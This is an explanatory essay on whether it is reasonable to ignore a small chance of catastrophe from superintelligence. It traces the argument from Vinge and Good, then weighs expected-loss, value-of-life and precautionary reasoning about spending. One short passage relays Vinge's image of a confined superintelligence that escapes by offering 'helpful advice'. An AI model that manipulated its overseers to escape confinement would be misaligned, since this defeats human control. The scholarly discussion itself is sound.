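# The "end of the human era" argument: is it reasonable to gamble on ignoring it?

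## Where the argument comes from and what kind of bet it describes

The "end of the human era" argument concerns how people should act on a small or unknown chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The supposed cause is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Proponents hold that ignoring the possibility is a bad bet even if catastrophe is unlikely, because the loss would be total and permanent. They therefore do not need to show that superintelligence is near or that it would probably do harm. Some opponents think the chance is too small to act on, others doubt that any precaution would help, and others think precaution has its own dangers.

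The phrase comes from an essay of 1993, whose author made a bolder claim: that the event was coming, and roughly when.

### A forecast with dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium. He wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on hardware, and Vinge was confident mostly because hardware had improved steadily over the previous few decades.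 The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The statistician I. J. Good had already described the mechanism behind the forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an article that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to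 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The reasoning depends on each step adding at least some fixed minimum of intelligence. If the gains shrink fast enough (10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many steps there are.

Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part. He thought a machine of that kind would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that physical extinction was one possible result. He also did not expect confinement to work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over the years, a prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

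Vinge acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the runaway might never begin. But he thought that if it could happen, it would, because automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He gave the argument its name but did not recommend the precaution that people now most often attach to it. He thought humans could still influence the starting conditions, where small actions might have large effects, but admitted that the right action might not be clear.

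### The argument without the dates

Dated forecasts of superhuman machines have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in a 1996 essay that a singularity would come by 2021, and later disowned the estimate. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, though his outer date of 2030 is still ahead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the singularity among the long-term issues, those "starting with the 2100s". But in his early 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, remarks that although the field long overestimated its own impact, most predictions of the last five years were too low.

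The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument less dependent on dates. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) extended the horizon from decades to centuries and argued that superintelligence would arrive in that time unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention got in the way. He wrote that an intelligence explosion might bring a cure for every known disease, or an end to the human race. So if there is "even a small chance" of such an explosion, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence the outcome. Chalmers based this advice on the size of the stakes instead of a forecast date like Vinge's.

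The article drew 26 commentaries. By Chalmers's count, about four embraced the prospect outright and about seven rejected it outright. Drew McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more worth discussing, and Daniel Dennett thought the same of people's dependence on the Internet. In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which leaves thousands for the Internet and millions for the environment. He granted that the thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody can make a reasoned judgment about that without doing a good deal of the thinking first.

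In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reject the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, but they also write that so large a potential loss justifies discussion even among people who think its probability is very small. The argument has two premises: that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument fails because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first requires something like human intelligence, only more of it, and a being with that kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. The second is plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching goals that someone else has fixed.

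Müller makes the point more generally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replying to critics who tried to end the debate by dismissing the singularity as a "myth". He argues that even philosophers with compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk "should acknowledge that they might be wrong", so discussion can be justified and fruitful even if the risk is very unlikely.

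Probability theory supports him, up to a point. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a degree of belief and multiplies its odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Someone who gives a danger one chance in 1,000, and then meets evidence 100 times more likely if the danger is real, moves to about 9%. No evidence can move someone who starts at zero. According to an article in Gizmodo, Good himself did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

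How much difference this modesty makes depends on the person's confidence. Suppose a philosopher is 95% sure that her refutation works, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if it failed and zero if it held. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If she is 99.99% sure, it falls to 0.001%. Müller's remark rules out zero but leaves open which of these two figures is reasonable, and the gap between them matters a good deal in discussions of spending.

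### Discussing, paying and stopping

People draw three conclusions from the argument, often without distinguishing them: that the risk is worth discussing, that it is worth spending money to address, and that it justifies stopping AI development.

Discussing the risk needs less justification than any other response. It costs a few salaries and yields information that any later decision would need. A probability above zero and a very large stake are nearly enough to justify it, which explains why Müller and Cannon can accept that the risk is worth discussing while rejecting the standard argument for danger.

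The case for spending money must also show that the spending would lower the risk by a worthwhile amount and do more good than the same money would do elsewhere. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the risk analyst Howard Kunreuther asked how much people should pay for a small cut in probabilities that are already extremely low. Mueller and Stewart (2011), who quote him in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, point out that one guard at one building's entrance makes a country safer, however microscopically, but this alone does not justify the guard's wages.

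Someone can accept that the argument deserves discussion and still doubt that it justifies spending large sums. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, a higher estimate of existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, roughly because a humanity in constant danger has a shorter future to protect. But he told Vanderbilt University in *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) that his result does not entirely diminish the importance of taking existential threats seriously.

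A halt to development needs even more support, and proving that the risk deserves academic discussion provides little of it. A halt would give up whatever benefits AI would have brought, which Chalmers suggests could include an end to poverty. It would also have to hold among rivals who each gain by breaking it, and Vinge expected laws to fail under that pressure. It would bind people who never agreed to it. Müller observes that people can be too cautious as well as too willing to take risks, and that both errors do harm.

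### The arithmetic of the bet

The standard tool for such choices is expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 1. Decision theorists use a more general measure, expected utility. They assign a value to each possible outcome of an act, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. According to the classical theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest total.

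A risk estimate should multiply the likelihood of a disaster by its consequences. Mueller and Stewart describe how the US Department of Homeland Security often scored potential terrorist targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target whose loss would be grave could thus earn protection even if nobody would ever attack it. Anyone who argues from the size of a catastrophe alone makes the same mistake. Mueller and Stewart also quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who says that worst-case thinking can support any position and its opposite. In his example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant society might run short of power and collapse.

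Multiplying requires a probability, and there may not be one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The legal scholar Sunstein (2014) applies the distinction to government regulation, where estimates of costs and benefits may span a wide range and officials may be unable to say how likely each point in the range is. Severe cases are usually called deep uncertainty. A roulette wheel is a risk in Knight's sense, but superintelligence is much closer to deep uncertainty, because there is no series of past cases to count and any probability given for it is someone's judgment.

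Neglect, meaning a choice to spend nothing or next to nothing on reducing a risk, belongs in the same calculation as any other act. A household that declines fire insurance has placed a bet, and usually saves the premium. Neglect can be the right choice, then, but it has consequences that its defenders must count. (Sunstein's phrase "probability neglect" refers to something else: a fixation on how bad an outcome would be that leaves people inattentive to how unlikely it is.)

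Suppose that an existential catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and that a precaution would mean a loss of 0.05, one two-thousandth as much, but remove a tenth of the risk. These figures are invented to illustrate the bet, and only their proportions matter.

| | Loss if the catastrophe would otherwise happen | Loss if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 100 | 0 |
| Precaution | 90.05 on average | 0.05 |

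Neglect comes out slightly ahead in the right-hand column and far behind in the left. Which act is better overall depends on how likely the left-hand column is, and a simple rule gives the point where the balance tips. Writing for Slate, Mueller and Stewart illustrate it with a dangerous curve in a road. An analyst estimates the yearly probability of an accident, the damage an accident does, and the degree to which a warning sign or a crash barrier would reduce either one. If the product of the three exceeds the cost of the sign or the barrier, the measure is worth having. In symbols, with probability p, share of the risk removed s, loss L and cost c, the rule is to act if

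p × s × L > c.

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the break-even probability, c / (s × L), above which the precaution is worth taking. Here it is 0.05 / (0.1 × 100) = 0.005, or 0.5%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 should take the precaution, and someone who puts it at one in 1,000 should not. The philosopher who is 95% sure of her refutation is exactly at the break-even probability.

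The method suits deep uncertainty because nobody has to supply a probability at the start. The calculation shows what a person would have to believe for the precaution to make sense. Mueller and Stewart applied it to the increase in American homeland security spending after 2001, which came to more than a trillion dollars over a decade. They found that the extra spending would have been justified only if it had stopped 167 attacks a year that each did $1 billion in damage, nearly one every two days. They could compare that figure with the history of terrorism, and they judged the spending excessive. Existential catastrophe has no comparable history, so two people can agree that the threshold is 0.5% and still disagree about whether the actual probability is above it.

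The threshold depends heavily on its inputs. If the precaution removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 5%; at 0.1% it rises to 50%. A halt to development that removed half the risk at a cost of 5 would break even at a probability of 10%, twenty times the figure for the cheaper measure. A person who counts the lives of all future generations might set the loss a thousand times higher, which would lower the threshold to one in 200,000. The formula puts no limit on L, so a large enough loss can justify almost any expense at almost any probability. Critics therefore compare the argument to Pascal's mugging, a case where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff leads to an absurd choice.

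Passing the test shows only that a precaution is better than doing nothing. At a probability of 2%, the precaution in the example returns four times its cost, but another use of the money that returned ten times its cost would be better. The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them or whether they agreed to the gamble.

### Four views of the bet

People dispute all four quantities and the rule that combines them. Some accept the rule and argue that even a small chance of catastrophe is worth reducing, because the loss is so large, and useful precautions require so little sacrifice, that the threshold lies well below any sensible estimate of the probability. Others defend precaution without using probabilities, by rules such as maximin (choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad) or minimax regret (choose the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best available act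 is smallest). A third group thinks it reasonable to give the risk little attention, because the catastrophe is too improbable, the available measures are too ineffective, or other problems are more pressing. A fourth group argues that delaying or forgoing advanced AI is also a gamble, because it brings its own risks and losses. Good's article, the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion, takes this side in its opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

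## The view that even a small chance is worth paying to reduce

People who hold this view accept the rule of expected loss and argue that the expected loss from ignoring the risk far exceeds the cost of reducing it. Many of them include the enormous number of people who might live in the future. But the version that requires the fewest assumptions counts only people now alive and uses the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to roads and pollution.

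### The price of a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis requires a dollar value for each death avoided, which economists derive from what people would pay to reduce small risks. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, defined as the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies use figures of around $10 million.

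In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applied this figure to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so the typical American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to avoid it. The payment can be spread out because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, a little over 5% of GDP.

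That amount is a ceiling because it is the value of removing the risk entirely. Spending that removes half the risk is worth half as much. The abstract of the final chapter, which Jones published in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, gives the same figures and makes the 5% conditional on how effective the spending is.

Jones compares the sum with the losses during Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was fairly short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. When he and two colleagues applied the value-of-life method to Covid-19, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, they found that Americans should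 have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid it. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari adds that Covid-19 plainly killed individuals and the measures against it had well-defined costs, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve.

### How much to spend if money only partly works

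Jones deals with that last problem by making the effect of spending uncertain in his model. He takes the development of AI as given, and asks in separate work how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Lashkari doubts that spending to reduce the risk can be analysed separately from the development of AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how AI develops.

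In the model, a typical person divides income between ordinary consumption and safety spending for T years. Humanity then either dies out or survives, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. Each further dollar of safety spending removes less risk than the one before. It also takes away more enjoyment, because people give up their least valuable consumption first. At the best budget, the enjoyment lost by spending the last dollar on safety equals the benefit of the risk it removes.

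Jones writes δ₀ for the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ for the share of that risk that money could ever eliminate, and ξ for the share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. After people have spent the equivalent of m years of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^m].

| | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial risk of extinction (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
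| Share that money could eliminate (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

With the baseline values, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625%. Even so, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best budget to 8.3%. If money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best budget falls to 5.9%, and none of the other single changes he tries brings it below 5%.

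Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not measure how likely spending is to be worthwhile. Drawing initial risks from between 0 and 0.2%, for example, would produce many more zeros.

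### When the best budget is zero

Neglect is the right choice in the model when even the first dollar returns less than it costs. Let W be what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Then the best budget is zero, approximately, if

ξ × T × W < 1.

The left side is the return on the first dollar. In the baseline case, Jones values the typical American's remaining life at 180 years of average consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left in ten years, which, with some discounting, lowers the figure to about 120. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so W is 120 × 0.5%, or 0.6. Multiplying by ξ (0.5) and T (10) gives 3. The first dollar returns about three dollars' worth of expected life, so people should spend to reduce the risk.

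If the initial risk is 0.1%, W falls to 0.06, the left side falls to 0.3, and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero if the risk stays at 1% but money can eliminate only a tenth of it, which lowers the left side to 0.6. With the other values at their baseline, the break-even initial risk is about 0.33%.

These results do not fit the $10 million figure Jones starts with. A budget of 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft, where Jones counts the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but only one year of the sacrifice. Counting all ten years of sacrifice removes T from the condition, which becomes ξ × W < 1. The baseline value then falls from 3 to 0.3, so the best budget is zero,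 and the break-even probability rises to about 3.3%. The simulated budgets would fall too. Jones presented the same parameters and results in slides from August 2025.

The case for paying still holds after the correction, but only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than Jones assumes in his baseline. Experts often estimate a larger risk. The median in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His assumption about effectiveness is also pessimistic, at least for the first few billion dollars. Few people would expect it to take a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, to remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk if cheap measures remain unfunded.

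Smaller budgets are much easier to defend. Jones's slides describe $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". Over ten years this comes to about $3,000 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worth the money if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that people don't have to believe the probability is 90% to want to act, and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Using another economic model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even an improbable catastrophe justifies very large spending on safety, and that in some cases the model's typical person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

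### Pricing a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley begin with particular measures and add up their costs, so they don't have to guess how spending a year's GDP would affect the risk. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is steady. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

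Their list includes prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A cut of that size would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone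 is worth $517 billion. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the measures would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as closely as our evidence allows, and they claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. No experiment supports this judgment about effectiveness. On their cautious assumptions, the measures would not be worth their cost if they cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

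Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for the pandemic measures. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, even if no pandemic could threaten civilization. They give no comparable calculation for AI, for which there is no past frequency to use.

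But AI accounts for only a small part of the total cost, at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe this decade would only have to believe that $10 billion could reduce that risk by one part in 650. This claim is far more modest than Jones's, and it is the hardest for someone who favors ignoring the risk to answer. They would have to argue that the risk is extremely small, that the research would achieve almost nothing, or that it might do harm.

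### If future people count

The argument so far counts only the loss to people now alive, which limits what they should pay. If the total risk were one in a million, eliminating it would be worth about $650 million to Americans at Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, and spending more would be a waste.

Counting future people raises the cap. In a modest version, Jones adds one future generation, equal in size to the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the amount at stake. In his model, the baseline budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero falls from about a third to 15%. If people count every year of sacrifice, tripling the stake lowers the break-even probability from about 3.3% to 1.1%.

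Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often go much further. Shulman and Thornley trace the longtermist argument to Nick Bostrom (2013), among others. Its premises are that an enormous number of people might live in the future, that their lives will probably be good, and that, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. If all three are true, extinction would be an overwhelming loss even apart from the deaths of everyone alive.

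Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" because a government that acted on it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They note that Bostrom makes a similar point. The government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the rest of the world. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Many people also reject the premise that it would be a terrible loss if future generations never existed. Voters would not keep such a government in office, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to set policy.

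They add that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction are also good ways to save people now alive, and each measure often reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research practices that halve the first chance remove half a percentage point. An early-warning system that halves the second chance would also remove half a point on its own, but it removes only a quarter of a point if the safer practices are already in place.

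This reply is most convincing while governments spend little. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year, so a government would have many cheap options before the two policies differed. The policies do differ on refuges, which might let a few survivors rebuild civilization but would save hardly anyone now alive. For refuges, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. An average of $5 per American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

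The compromise is less useful to someone who thinks the probability is extremely small. The interests of present people justify only a small budget if the probability is one in a million, and almost nothing if it is one in a billion. Only the huge number of possible future people can justify a large budget at such odds, and critics compare arguments of this kind to Pascal's mugging.

### Is everyone's death the sum of individual deaths?

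Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around one in 10,000, that kill only a few people. Jones applies it to a risk 100 times larger that would kill everyone at once.

What people would pay to avoid a small risk can't be scaled up indefinitely for larger ones, because their money is limited. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death does not have $10 million to avoid certain death, and many people could not raise even $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. Jones's model accounts for this by making each further cut in consumption hurt more than the last. A simpler calculation that ignores this effect, among other simplifications, gives a baseline budget of 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% in the full model.

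It is harder to say how to value the loss when everyone dies together. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but she points out that Jones has to treat the loss of humanity as the sum of individual losses. Actual spending suggests that societies may not value it that way. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion, on a generous count, on defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone, and lowered the risk of an asteroid destroying its population over ten years by about 12 in a million. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

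The response to Covid-19 also supports this view. A loss of 4% of GDP is about $3,400 a person. If accepting that loss saved as many people as the virus would kill at a mortality rate of 0.3%, Americans paid about $1.1 million for each life saved.

But government spending is poor evidence of how much citizens value their lives. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may care a great deal about extinction and still be bad at judging very small probabilities. Countries can also free-ride, because deflecting an asteroid protects even those that paid nothing. She expects this problem to be worse with AI, since a country that holds back for safety gives up profits that its rivals can take. And the prospect of everyone else dying too does not usually give a person less reason to stay alive,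 and would give a parent more.

If the lower value of $0.75 million a life is right, Shulman and Thornley's full list could cost more than it is worth. By their cautious estimates, it would cost up to $400 billion and bring about $350 billion in benefits, even if it lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points. To be worthwhile, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by about one in 7,000 instead of one in 65,000. The objection therefore seriously weakens the case for large budgets, but weakens the case for small ones much less. Value-of-life figures may also understate the loss. Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that do not end in death, such as an extreme concentration of political power. A calculation that counts only deaths would leave out a permanent loss of human control in which everyone survived.

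### Paying to prevent several catastrophes

AI is one of several possible catastrophes, and money spent on averting one is not available for the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that, as a result, the usual rule of taking any measure whose benefit exceeds its cost can fail.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at some future date, and each would halve people's consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. People would give up as much as 40% to prevent one disaster, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, because sacrifices hurt more as people become poorer. After giving up 40% to prevent the first, they would have 60% of their consumption left and would give up at most a third of that to prevent the second. A third is less than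 the 35% cost, so they should prevent one disaster and accept the other.

The order of priorities can change as well. In another of their examples, with three possible catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the greatest benefit relative to its cost. A society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but the best policy overall is to prevent the second and third and not the first. Showing that AI was the worst danger would therefore not show that the best policy includes preventing it.

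In Martin and Pindyck's analysis, other dangers can also make prevention more valuable. In their example with two disasters, people would pay 40% to prevent one while the other still threatens, but only 33% if the other did not exist. The second threat makes them expect to be poorer, so they have more need of what they can save. This holds for disasters that reduce consumption, but a danger that might kill people first makes protecting them from AI less valuable. However, Jones thinks the other risks are too small to change his results much.

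The other reply is that the problem arises only when projects are large compared with the economy, or small but very numerous. A few small projects leave people about as rich as before, so the ordinary rule still applies to each. Ten billion dollars over a decade is about 0.003% of American GDP over the same period, and nobody has to give up a pandemic programme to pay for it. Spending 8% of GDP a year does raise the problem. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), a later paper that counts deaths as well as lost income, estimates that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption, so anyone who proposes a budget of that size for AI has to weigh it against preventing pandemics.

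## The view that precaution is justified without a probability

The cost-benefit case for precaution requires a probability of catastrophe, or at least a judgment that the probability is above some threshold. Other defenders of precaution doubt that anyone can estimate that probability for superintelligence, and think people can decide without it. They compare the possible outcomes of each choice without weighting them by likelihood, or appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for protecting against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is likely.

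### Two forms of the principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators had often disregarded a possible harm because nobody had proved a causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease. By the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The usual example of a weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It does not specify which measures to take, and because they must be cost-effective, someone still has to compare what a measure costs with what it achieves.

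A strong form of the precautionary principle came out of the 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Their statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Defenders ask for proof of safety up to some agreed standard, though critics sometimes take the statement to demand absolute certainty, which nobody could provide. Defenders add that the burden affects what people find out. A company may prefer not to look for dangers if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, and having to show that the product is safe gives it a reason to look.

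The weak form is an argument against doing nothing about superintelligence until someone proves the danger. It has less force against a person who has considered the evidence and thinks the danger is remote, since that person is not using uncertainty as an excuse. The strong form would require a company to show that a superintelligent system was safe before building it, even if the company thought the danger was remote.

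Cass Sunstein, probably the principle's best-known critic, calls the weak form trivial because everyone already takes precautions without absolute proof. But the encyclopedia notes many historical cases in which people used the lack of irrefutable proof to argue against regulation. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), treats the weak form as a restriction on methods: governments should avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyze. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis violates this restriction when it has no probabilities to work with.

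Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, doubts that the precautionary principle helps much with AI. Most versions apply only when the evidence of harm reaches some scientific threshold, and experts disagree so strongly about AI that the evidence may fall short. The right threshold is open to debate, but requiring experts to agree would defeat the purpose of even the weak form of the principle, which is meant to guide people while experts disagree.

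### Choosing by the worst outcome

The simplest rule that doesn't use probabilities is maximin, which compares only the worst outcome of each option. Suppose that continuing to develop AI yields 100 if AI proves harmless and −1000 if it proves catastrophic, while holding back yields 20 in the first case and 0 in the second. The worst outcome is −1000 for continuing and 0 for holding back, so maximin favors holding back.

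Minimax regret leads to the same choice. Regret is how much worse off people end up than they could have been, and the rule picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. That option is holding back, with a maximum regret of 80 if AI is harmless, compared with 1000 for proceeding if AI is catastrophic.

With the same numbers, someone using expected utility would proceed if the chance of catastrophe was below about 7.4%, but someone using maximin would hold back even if it was one in a billion.

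Few people accept maximin as a rule for every decision. The encyclopedia gives the example of a choice between an act that yields 7 or 6 and an act that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the bad case has only a 1% chance. Defenders therefore restrict the rule to special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004), following John Rawls, names three conditions:

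- People lack information about the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt what they have.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they find unacceptable.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), as the encyclopedia explains, Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic.

Gardiner thinks a reasonable case can be made that climate change meets the first three conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and the probabilities of abrupt change are unknown. The estimated cost of stabilizing emissions was 2% of world production, which he considers small compared with the possible losses. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out that a permanent loss of 2% would delay the doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062.

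Superintelligence easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since its possible outcomes include human extinction. It also meets the condition about probabilities, at least in Gardiner's wording. Researchers offer estimates, but there is good reason to doubt them because there are no past cases to count. Steel describes the condition more strictly, as requiring that nothing is known about the probabilities, and superintelligence would probably not meet it. Someone who thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe is too high and one in a trillion is too low already knows something about the probability, and it would be odd to ignore that knowledge.

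The condition about gains is much harder to meet, and whether it is met depends on the precaution. Most people would hardly notice the cost of the $10 billion research programme that Shulman and Thornley propose. A permanent ban would give up whatever superintelligence might do to advance medicine and reduce poverty, and people who are ill now would care about that a great deal. A delay of a few years falls between the two. Schelling's calculation suggests that a society might hardly miss gains that arrive two years late, although some of its members would die before the gains arrived.

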